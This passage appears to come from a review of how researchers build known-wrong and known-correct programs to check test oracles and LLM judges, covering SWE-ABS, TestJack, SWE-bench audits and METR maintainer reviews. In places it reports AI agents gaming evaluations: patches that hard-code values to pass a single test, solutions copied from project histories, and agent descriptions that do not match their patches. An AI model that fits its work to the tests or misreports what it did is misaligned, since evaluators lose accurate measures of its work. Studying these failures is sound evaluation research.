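Language models can also write wrong items directly, which produces more natural errors than fixed rules do. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a corpus for testing language models as judges in which this approach went badly wrong. For each short text, a DeepSeek model wrote two answers in Turkish, one faithful to the text and one that was supposed to be wrong, and the judge had to choose the faithful one.

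One judge, GLM, chose correctly on 64% of 500 Turkish items written by DeepSeek, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The same gap had appeared in an earlier sample of 50. When a Gemini model wrote the Turkish items, GLM chose correctly every time. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's items.

Then Ballı read the items. The program had cut DeepSeek's answers off at five tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit intended only for the judges' one-letter replies. Of the supposedly wrong answers, 81.0% were the start of a polite opening such as "Of course", 12.2% copied the correct answer word for word, and 6.8% were other fragments. None was a valid wrong answer. After Ballı raised the limit, 98.8% were valid, and GLM chose correctly on all 80 items in a new test.

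The copied answers are like equivalent mutants. The right answer and the supposedly wrong one were the same, so no judge could tell them apart, yet each of these items could count against the judge. Larger samples did not help because they repeated the same fault.

Ballı generated wrong sentences with a program that changed the first number in a Turkish sentence. The program was given 50 sentences, and Ballı deliberately made it skip the edit at random, which left 20 unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original correctly identified all 20 unchanged sentences and all 30 changed ones, without anyone having to read them.

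Ballı argues that a corpus can be checked mechanically if it was made by fixed edits, but not if a language model wrote it. The experiment supports this only in part, because the fault it introduced is one that a text comparison is sure to find. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that were copies, and a word count would have raised suspicion about most of the rest, since they averaged two words. A text comparison also shows only that a sentence changed, not that it became false. The renumbered GPU blocks are a software example, since the code changed but the program still works.

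Where no mechanical check is available, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any results. If a fraction *p* of the items are faulty, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

This gives 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 459 if only 1% are. Reading a handful is therefore a good way to detect a badly broken corpus, but it would probably miss the errors in a corpus with only a few wrong labels.

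Wrong programs are easier to check than wrong answers because anyone can run them. Du and colleagues used a language model to help devise some of their mutation rules and to write many of their inputs. Each mutant still needed a witness and each input had to pass the validity gate, so a bad suggestion from the model would mostly have wasted computing time.

### Confirming the intended fault and no other

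A witness shows that a program is wrong but not why. That is enough to measure an overall miss rate, but not to find out whether a particular check works. Veit's wrong fix for the project search failed all three hidden checks, so one of them could have been broken without anyone noticing.

Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, a single-author paper, sets a stricter rule. The programs are plugins for educational software, and the faults fall into eight kinds, such as collecting data without consent or giving a user too much authority. For each kind *f*, a separate check *H<sub>f</sub>* returns 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is not. A mutant *p*′, made from a clean plugin *p*, counts as a valid example of fault *f* only if

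$$H_f(p)=0,\qquad H_f(p')=1,\qquad H_g(p')=H_g(p)\ \text{ for every other kind } g.$$

The mutant must differ from the clean plugin only in having the fault. If a consent check then fails to reject a mutant that collects data without consent, the check is defective. Any other check that rejects that mutant is probably doing so for the wrong reason.

Kadir applied 40 edits separately to each of 120 clean plugins, and all 4,800 resulting mutants met the rule. Of the 1,440 mutants used in the study, basic functional, security and dependency checks rejected 25.3%. Adding checks for the plugins' specific rules, such as those on consent and authority, raised this to 100%. Neither set of checks rejected any of the clean plugins.

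The perfect score is less impressive because Kadir wrote both the checks that validate the mutants and the checks under test from the same specifications. The two sets are separate code, but some of the checks read the same fields of a plugin. If both look for a field marked "consent not required", they will agree even if the plugin never collects any data. Kadir acknowledges this and says the result shows consistency with the written rules, not an ability to find real defects. A test on real defects covered only a general-purpose security scanner, which found none of 16 known vulnerabilities in the learning platform Moodle.

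## Where do realistic wrong programs come from?

The rules easily produced thousands of faulty GPU kernels, but no programmer had made those mistakes. A check could reject all of them and still accept the errors that people and AI agents make. More realistic wrong programs come from people's own mistakes, from language models told to write wrong ones, and from submissions that passed an evaluation before someone found the fault.

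| Source | Cost | Realism | Evidence that the program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's mistakes | Low if a course or contest has kept them, higher for old bugs that somebody must isolate | High, but mostly short exercises, or bugs that somebody noticed | Usually a failing test |
| Patches written to be wrong | About $2.50 per task in one system | Depends on what the model thinks a plausible mistake looks like | A model's judgement, often with a failing test |
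| Submissions caught later | About $9 per submission examined in one system | Highest, since agents submitted them as answers | A failing test, and a model's judgement that the task requires what it checks |

### Students and contestants

Programming courses need wrong programs to grade the tests students write. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2018) calls a correct implementation of an assignment a wheat (a positive control) and a faulty one a chaff (a negative control).

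An instructor can build each chaff around a common student mistake. In the sorting example, a student might store the records in a table with one slot per key, which would lose records with repeated keys. The "wrong" label is reliable because the instructor inserted the fault and knows an input that reveals it.

A course also needs more than one wheat. With only one, it might accept a student's test that wrongly demands a particular order for records with equal keys, as suite C does in the sorting example. A second wheat that orders those records differently would expose the mistake.

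Student submissions are even easier to collect, but their labels usually come from the instructor's tests. A wrong program that passes those tests is labeled correct, so the set of wrong programs lacks exactly the faults that the tests miss.

Programming contests offer millions of submissions, with the same problem on a larger scale. When a contest site rejects a program for a wrong answer, it has a witness, which is an input on which the program fails. But many contestants make the same mistake. Suppose 90 submissions fail on large numbers and one fails on an empty list. A test suite that includes a large number but no empty list rejects 90 of the 91, or about 99%, although it catches only one of the two errors.

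TC-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), deals with this by building a matrix in which each row is a wrong submission, each column is a test, and a 1 means that the test rejects the submission. The number of wrong programs kept equals the matrix's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. An algorithm picks programs whose failures differ as much as possible. In the example, two programs would remain, and the suite's score would drop from 99% to 50%.

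On TC-Bench, the best methods for generating tests with language models reject only about 60% of the wrong programs. The benchmark excludes repeated, easy errors by design, so this result doesn't mean 40% of ordinary wrong submissions would get through.

*HardTests* (2025) uses a language model to generate tests for about 47,000 contest problems. Among programs written by language models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was 11.3 percentage points higher with these tests than with existing ones.

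The contest site Codeforces also lets contestants "hack" a rival's solution by supplying an input on which it fails. A hacked solution had already passed some of the site's tests, so it is usually a harder negative control than one that failed immediately. *Codehacks* (2025) collects 288,617 of these inputs for 5,578 problems, but includes source code for only 2,196 of the solutions they break.

Contest programs typically read text, calculate an answer, and print it. They rarely use a database or a network, so they can't show whether a test would catch a program like the currency service that hides a refused posting.

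### Old bugs and deliberately flawed code

For larger programs, a project's history is a good source. Defects4J, published by Just, Jalali and Ernst in 2014, is a collection of bugs from open-source Java programs. Developers often fix a bug and tidy up other code in the same change, but in Defects4J each faulty version differs from its fixed version only in the bug. Each bug comes with at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one.

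Anyone using a restored bug to examine a project's tests has to leave out the tests that developers added with the fix. Otherwise the suite will reject the bug using tests written specifically for it. Restored bugs are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed, reproduced and fixed.

Security researchers use a different kind of collection to test static analysers, which look for weaknesses in source code without running it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), which includes the Juliet test suites. A Juliet test case pairs a flawed piece of code with one or more sound versions. For example, the flawed version might copy text into a space too small to hold it, while the sound version makes sure the text fits.

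The Juliet test suite pairs flawed code with sound versions, and an analyser should flag only the flawed ones. An analyser that warns about every copy operation catches the flaw but also rejects the sound version, like the harness that refused every symlink. The labels are reliable because the suite's developers inserted the flaws on purpose. But most of the programs are short and artificial, so a tool that finds a flaw in Juliet may miss the same flaw when it is spread across several files of a large program.

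### Patches written to be wrong

In the preprint *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write wrong patches for SWE-bench tasks, then write tests to reject them. The system mostly uses GPT-5 and works in two stages.

In the first stage, which requires no wrong patches, the agent sees the bug report, the developers' fix and the official tests, and writes additional tests. It then loosens any of these tests that depend too closely on the details of the fix, and adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run.

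The second stage uses negative controls:

1. An agent writes a patch that passes the official tests but behaves wrongly. It has to explain why the patch is wrong and why the tests miss the fault. By default, it writes at most two such patches per task.
2. Language models cast three votes on whether the patch concerns the reported bug, and on whether it behaves differently from the developers' fix.
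3. The system runs the patch against the tests from the first stage. If a wrong patch passes, an agent adds a test that the developers' fix passes and the wrong patch fails. If an equivalent patch fails, an agent loosens the tests that rejected it.

One wrong patch was for Astropy, an astronomy library that reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The developers' fix accepts the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong patch accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the official tests covered only the first two.

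The vote matters because the agent's patches don't always match its descriptions of them. It described one patch to the plotting library Matplotlib as changing how a function handles grid lines, but the patch differed from the developers' fix only by a missing comment. Yu and colleagues labelled 100 patches by hand, and the models' answers matched their labels on 98.

The 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by people, had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the official tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

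Some of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. Django, a toolkit for websites, has a "Save as new" button that creates a copy of a record. The button should appear for users who can add records, but one agent's patch showed it only to users who can both add and change them. The official tests included no user who can add records but not change them.

Other rejections are debatable. In another Django task, the software had to pass a database password to a separate program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. A new test used a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they left out the conversion. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether those patches are wrong depends on whether Django ought to support numeric passwords.

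The new tests also contained mistakes. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests that enforced some peculiarity of the developers' fix. One test limited displayed text to 42 characters because the developers had picked that number, although the bug report set no limit. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches, so nearly a quarter of the 2,184 rejections come from tasks whose tests needed manual repair.

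### Measuring how lax a test is

Deliberately wrong patches can also be used to grade a single test. An agent repairing a bug may first write a test that reproduces it, then use that test to judge its own repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) argues that the fail-to-pass rule is too weak a standard for these tests.

Its main example is a bug in the algebra library SymPy, which left out the brackets around certain denominators when printing. An expression such as *a*/(1/*b*) printed as *a*/1/*b*, which has a different value. One generated test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text. The test met the fail-to-pass rule, but it also accepted a wrong patch that simplified the expression before printing it and left the fault in place.

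To measure this weakness, a language model writes altered versions of the developers' fix. Some hide the symptom, some repair only part of the bug, and some work only for particular inputs. Each altered patch is run against the generated test and the developers' own test, with four possible outcomes:

| | Passes developers' test | Fails developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes generated test | α | β |
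| Fails generated test | γ | δ |

The laxity rate is the share of altered patches that the generated test accepts and the developers' test rejects:

$$\text{laxity rate}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta}$$

Suppose the generated test accepts nine of 20 altered patches, and the developers' test rejects five of those nine. The laxity rate is then 5/20, or 0.25. The other four patches it accepted don't count, even if they are wrong, because the developers' test accepted them too. The rate therefore can't reveal a weakness that the two tests share.

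A repair agent using GPT-5-mini then tried to fix each bug both with and without a generated test. A fix counted as successful if it passed the developers' tests.

| Kind of generated test | Bug–test pairs | Repaired without it | Repaired with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the fail-to-pass rule, low laxity | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Meets the fail-to-pass rule, high laxity | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
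| Does not meet the rule | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

The first two groups are the same size because the cutoff, 0.202, was the median laxity rate, so their sizes don't show how common lax tests are. The comparison also doesn't prove that laxity caused the difference, since bugs that are easier to test precisely may also be the ones where a test helps more. But the same pattern appeared for each of the four systems that wrote the tests.

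A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers built CoHarden, a repair system that writes altered versions of its own patch and tightens its test if too many of them pass. It has no developers' test to compare with during a repair, so it uses the previous version of its own test. CoHarden repaired 69.4% of 433 bugs. Without the tightening step it repaired 61.0%, although more of its tests met the fail-to-pass rule (82.6% without the step, 78.9% with it).

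The paper also reports that when the same agent writes both a test and a patch, the two tend to be wrong together. Both were wrong for 19.9% of the bugs, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. An agent's own tests are therefore a poor way to sort its patches into pools of correct and wrong programs.

### Pools of real attempts

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades generated tests with patches that agents wrote while trying to solve the task. The benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches. The 27,749 patches that pass the official tests form the correct pool, and the 54,830 that fail form the incorrect pool. The average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones, with near-duplicates removed.

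An agent writes a test suite for each task, and the benchmark runs that suite on both pools. The strictest score counts a task only if the suite meets the fail-to-pass rule, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one. The best of 12 agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, met all three conditions on 9.21% of the tasks. Its suites rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

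Lu and colleagues' strictest score is low partly because their pools are large. If a suite had a 98% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, it would judge all 134 patches of an average task correctly only about 7% of the time (0.98¹³⁴ ≈ 0.07). Real verdicts aren't independent, because many patches share a fault, but adding patches still makes the score harder to achieve. The averages for each pool are easier to interpret.

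All these scores depend on the official tests being correct. Lu and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to exclude tasks whose tests looked too weak or too specific, but some doubtful labels remain. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the bug report doesn't specify. An agent-written test suite didn't check the order and accepted a patch from the pool of incorrect patches, which counted as a mistake by the suite.

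### Wrong submissions that had passed

A wrong submission that has already passed is an especially useful negative control because it reveals an error the oracle misses. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding such submissions by looking for requirements that a passing attempt doesn't meet.

One AI agent audits the trial as follows:

1. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the trial's patch, one with the reference solution and one with no patch, as a null submission.
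2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements, and notes which ones the official tests cover and which ones the trial seems to meet.
3. It looks for code that no test runs, answers copied from the tests, and other defects. It may also make mutants of the trial's code to find behaviour that the tests don't check.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the trial and pass on the reference solution.
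5. It reports the fault, the requirement concerned and the reason the official tests missed it.

A second agent then checks each new test against the task description, without using the reference solution to infer what the task requires. This review is meant to remove tests like the one that enforced a 42-character limit. The trial counts as refuted if it fails at least one valid test, and that test is the witness.

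When a requirement is only implied, TestJack checks how many of the other AI models that passed the task met it. If most did, TestJack treats the requirement as something a reader could work out and refutes the trials that missed it. If most did not, it attributes the failure to the task description. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may excuse a real fault that most models share.

They audited 4,487 passing trials from five benchmarks and refuted 1,545, just over a third.

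| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| **Total** | **4,487** | **1,545** | **34.4%** |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the refutations. Without it, the share is 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

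In one refuted trial, the agent had to make Navidrome, a music server, keep a list of each album's image files. The agent added the list to the program but never created the database column for it. The only official test checked that the program could find `cover.jpg` in a folder, which needs no database. TestJack's witness set up a temporary database and looked for the missing column.

Another was for Open Library, an online catalogue that had to report how many notes it could not move because of a conflict. The official test had one conflict, and the agent's code always reported 1. A test with two conflicts reveals this, but the case is not clear-cut because the task description mentions recording "one failure". Yao and colleagues therefore rely more on two other witnesses. One shows that a conflict stops the program from moving notes that have no conflict, and the other shows that a related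 function still deletes notes it should keep.

Both the auditor and the reviewer are language models, and Yao and colleagues don't report how often human reviewers agree with them. Anyone can review a witness by running the test and reading the requirement it is supposed to check. Until somebody does this for a good sample, 34.4% is best read as the share that TestJack refuted, which may differ from the share that is wrong.

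The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is also well below the 19.8% that the SWE-ABS tests rejected on the same benchmark. Yao and colleagues examined new patches written with GPT-5.6 Sol, while Yu and colleagues took patches from agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. TestJack also discards tests of behaviour that the task doesn't request. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on these tasks, or TestJack may be more lenient, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

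Either way, the refutations cast doubt on some of SWEPatchTest's labels. Its correct pool consists of patches that passed the official tests, and nearly three-quarters of the benchmark's tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. The suites written with GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 34.3% of the "correct" DeepSWE patches, compared with 79.2% of those from SWE-bench Multilingual. The suites may have been too strict on DeepSWE, but some of the patches they rejected may have been wrong.

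### Turning refuted trials into a corpus

Yao and colleagues use their refutations to correct benchmark scores, but the refuted trials could also form a known-bad corpus. Each entry would need the trial's patch, the witness, the reference solution and the requirement that the patch violates.

The corpus would have two biases. The audit included only passing trials, so the official tests accept every patch in the corpus. It therefore can't measure what share of all wrong submissions those tests miss. A suite that includes the witnesses would reject every patch. As with the GPU mutants, a fair score therefore has to come from faults that the developer did not use to improve the tests.

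A cheaper version of TestJack builds the corpus by auditing a few randomly chosen trials for each task, then running the resulting witnesses on all the other passing trials. On three benchmarks it cost about $4,000, 84.6% less than the full audit. The full audit must therefore have cost about $26,000, or roughly $9 per trial and $21 per refuted trial.

The cheaper version found 72.4% of the trials that the full audit had refuted. But it refuted 1,863 trials in total, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. In one task, a monitoring program counts successful checks and announces a recovery after two. The reference solution resets the counter before making the announcement and reports 0, while all seven trials reported 2. The description doesn't specify which is right, so a shared test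 would wrongly refute all seven. A corpus should include only trials where someone has confirmed that the witness applies.

### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Mutants take less work to produce than any of these collections, so testers have long wanted to know whether they can replace real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, detecting mutants correlated with detecting real faults, although the available mutation rules did not represent some faults. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed additional mutants. The other 27% included faults that no small rule-based change resembled, such as a wrong choice of algorithm.

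Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this correlation may come from the number of tests. A suite of 100 tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more real faults than a suite of 10, even if the mutants give no information about which tests are good. Among suites of equal size, they found that the correlation was weak. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size, so mutants were still useful for improving tests.

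A third paper, *Revisiting the Relationship between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), questioned the correction itself. It argued that testers who want to kill more mutants write more tests, so a larger suite is partly a result of using mutants and suite size is not a separate influence to hold constant.

Newer studies raise the same question about wrong patches written by language models. In SWE-ABS, the first stage lowered the agents' average score by 11.3 percentage points, and the second stage, which added tests based on wrong patches, increased the drop to 14.6 points. The artificial faults therefore led to tests that rejected more real submissions. But the second stage also gave the system more attempts at writing tests. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with an equal number of tests written without wrong patches, so part of the gain may come from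 having more tests.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* avoids some of this difficulty by comparing individual tests. Tests that rejected more artificial faults were more helpful to an agent repairing a real bug. CoHarden also repaired 69.4% of bugs, compared with 63.8% for a version of the agent that simply refined its work for up to five rounds.

The evidence against relying on artificial faults comes from Yao and colleagues. They ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, and its tests caught only 9.9% of the trials that TestJack had refuted. The comparison favours TestJack because TestJack's own verdicts determine what counts as a catch. TestJack's auditor also sees each submission before writing a test, while SWE-ABS has to predict what agents will get wrong.

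A fault in one DeepSWE task shows how hard that guess is. An agent asked to add a cookie store to httpx, a Python library for web requests, wrote code that lost the "secure" flag when it imported a cookie, so the program could send the cookie over an unencrypted connection. The official tests didn't cover this case because they checked the import with an ordinary cookie and checked the secure flag on cookies that arrived another way.

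A mutation could have produced the same fault by dropping the secure flag from the reference solution's import code. But the task also involves expiry dates, domains, paths and several forms of input. SWE-ABS generates at most two wrong patches per task by default, so it can easily miss a realistic fault that it is able to produce.

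## Does a stricter test also reject correct software?

A stricter test rejects correct software if it checks details that the requirement leaves open. A known-bad corpus contains no correct software, so it can't reveal this mistake and can even encourage it. If a program must pass every test in a suite, adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that the suite accepts, as Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (2026), a preprint. The suite's score on a known-bad corpus therefore never falls when a developer adds a test, even a senseless one, and a suite that rejects every program gets a perfect score.

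Less extreme tools also reject correct programs. The reconstructed fuzzer for GPU kernels caught more mutants than KernelBench's own inputs, but it also rejected correct kernels. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce a reported bug, that used such tests to filter generated patches. Of the patches that passed, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter rejected 80% of the correct patches.

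A suite can be too strict and too lax at once, like suite C in the sorting example. If it checked the caller's own list, it would be stricter but wouldn't reject any more correct programs. Allowing either order for records with equal keys would make it more lenient, and none of the eight wrong programs would pass as a result.

### Tests that encode the reference solution

A reference solution is only one correct program, and tests written alongside it tend to fit it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user reported that pylint's program for drawing class diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their new tests import it by name. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so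 a correct fix without it fails with an import error.

These tests would look perfect if the only controls were the reference solution and wrong patches. The reference would pass, and practically every wrong patch would fail, because a wrong patch is as unlikely as another correct patch to contain a function called `get_annotation`. To reveal the problem, the controls must also include a second correct fix that doesn't use that name.

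In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the developers fixed three bugs in one change, but the task description covers only one of them. A patch that fixes only that bug fails the tests for the other two, while the reference solution passes all the tests.

Correct patches often differ from the reference. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program. Tests written later can also wrongly reject such patches, as some of the tests added by SWE-ABS did.

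### Choosing positive controls

A good set of positive controls covers the choices the requirement leaves to the programmer, as the five correct sorting programs do by using different algorithms. For a program that writes a data file, the set would include every permitted format, such as reordered fields where order has no meaning. It would also include unusual but legal behaviour. If each control differs from the reference in only one way, a rejection points to the check that is too strict.

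*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a tool that checks a record of what an AI agent did: the tools it called, the results it received and the answer it gave. The test corpus has 30 records with a fault, 15 ordinary valid records, and ten unusual but valid records that an over-strict rule might reject. Six of those ten are listed here, each with an example of a rule it would expose.

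| Valid behaviour | Over-strict rule it would expose |
|---|---|
| Skips an optional tool | Every permitted tool must run |
| Reads a record twice, which no rule forbids | No tool may run twice |
| Makes an extra read before an update | The calls must match one exact sequence |
| Uses a permitted value other than the default | Only the default value is allowed |
| Sends an extra parameter that is neither required nor forbidden | Only listed parameters are allowed |
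| Answers from public fields, although the tool also returned a restricted one | No restricted field may appear in a tool's results |

The correct label depends on the workflow's rules. In another record, an agent searches a product catalogue before fetching the product. The search counts as a fault because the task's rules allow only the fetch.

AgentTrustCI rejected all 30 faults and accepted all 25 valid records. But Gupta wrote both the checks and the records, and warns that zero false rejections among 25 valid records does not estimate the rate in real use. The published rules would reject some correct answers, because they require any number with two or more digits in the answer to appear somewhere in the tools' results. An agent that finds 40 items in one warehouse and 25 in another, and correctly answers 65, would fail for inventing a quantity. All 25 valid records passed, so none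 of them can contain an answer like that.

A larger and more varied set of correct examples can expose false rejections that a small one misses. Wu and colleagues describe a patch filter based on the assumption that a correct repair changes the program's behaviour less in passing tests than in failing ones. The filter accepted all 29 correct patches in a sample from automatic repair systems, but it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers (8.2%). Some of these valid repairs had changed the order of the program's operations.

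Positive controls also need trustworthy labels, and correct programs are harder to label than wrong ones because no single input can prove that a program is correct. In one experiment, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. In another, generated tests contradicted the "correct" label on 16 of 257 patches. Closer inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and the other six cases were false alarms.

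### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has audited two benchmarks whose tests came from real projects. It created the first, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published its audit of those 500 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

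| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks chosen for review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | at least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks found broken | 82 | 249 by engineers, 200 by AI agents with a researcher |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 87.1% and 69.9% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 34.1% and 27.4% |

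The 59.4% is a poor estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches can cause such failures. If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the full benchmark is broken. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforced particular details of the code, as in the pylint example. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out, as in the SymPy example, and 5.1% had other problems.

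OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks and could run the tests and inspect earlier attempts at each task, and a researcher made the final decision. Engineers also judged the tasks before seeing the automated analysis. They called more tasks broken than the agents did, and their explanations overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

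These engineers reviewed only tasks already suspected of being broken. Including tasks that the filter had passed would have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken and how many broken tasks the filter missed.

In one SWE-bench Pro task, a program must write out the entries of a table of contents. The description specifies the spacing character by character, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A program that follows the description exactly therefore fails.

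The 30% figure also includes tests that are too lax, which raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Excluding those tasks lowers the engineers' total from 34.1% to 24.7%, leaving tasks where the main problem was an over-strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post about one person's audit of the whole set, gives a similar estimate of 15–24% for unsolvable tasks.

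Some models must have passed tests that reviewers considered unfair, so "unsolvable" can't be literally true of all of them. If no model could pass the 24.7%, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, but OpenAI reports that the best score had reached 80.3%. The models may have guessed the missing detail or already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

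### A competitor's comparison

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, puts SWE-bench Pro's false acceptance rate at 8% and its false rejection rate at 25% on its website. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem.

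| | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve has an interest in this result, and other evidence conflicts with it. TestJack refuted a larger share of passing trials on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that DeepSWE is laxer. Both results depend on language models as judges, so neither settles the question.

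DeepSWE has also failed a basic positive control. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the reference solution for each of the 113 tasks against that task's own tests. Four failed, and all four failed again when rerun alone. The cause could be a bad task, an unstable test or a change in software the task depends on. A random sample of 30 tasks has about a 29% chance of missing all four, so Datacurve's low figure for false rejections does not guarantee that the other tasks are sound.

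In Kim's first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim suspected a shared cause and found that the machine running the tests was missing a component. Datacurve later announced in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) that it had corrected outdated dependencies and removed unstable tests from some tasks. Most models' scores changed by only a few points.

### When the oracle is a person

Human reviewers also reject good work, so they need positive controls too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. All had passed the tests for their tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

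METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the 47. But they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

METR divided each model's approval rate by the 68% baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers would approve 34% of its patches. The adjusted scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower on average than the models' automated test scores. METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A small check supported this, since maintainers found a valid patch among the failing ones for only one of 27 tasks.

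The gap doesn't measure false acceptance by the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style, and those can still work correctly. The models are also older, and they had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human developer would.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error bars. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good patches by AI models as often as they reject good patches by people, and that they never approve a bad one. Adding some patches with known faults would have tested the second assumption.

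### Correcting a pass rate

The same reasoning gives a general correction for a benchmark score. Let *p* be the true share of correct submissions and *q* the share that pass. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The passing submissions are the correct ones that the oracle doesn't reject plus the wrong ones that it accepts:

$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)a.$$

Solving for *p* gives

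$$p=\frac{q-a}{1-r-a}.$$

Suppose half the submissions pass, and the oracle accepts 20% of wrong ones and rejects 5% of correct ones. Then *p* = (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.40. To check this, take 100 submissions, of which 40 are correct. The oracle passes 38 of the 40 correct ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, or 50 in total. METR's adjustment is the special case where *a* = 0 and *r* = 0.32, which reduces the formula to *q*/0.68.

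The estimate of *p* is sensitive to errors in *a* and *r*. If *a* were really 0.30 in this example, *p* would be 0.31. If *a* and *r* add up to 1, correct and wrong submissions pass equally often, so the score contains no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero.

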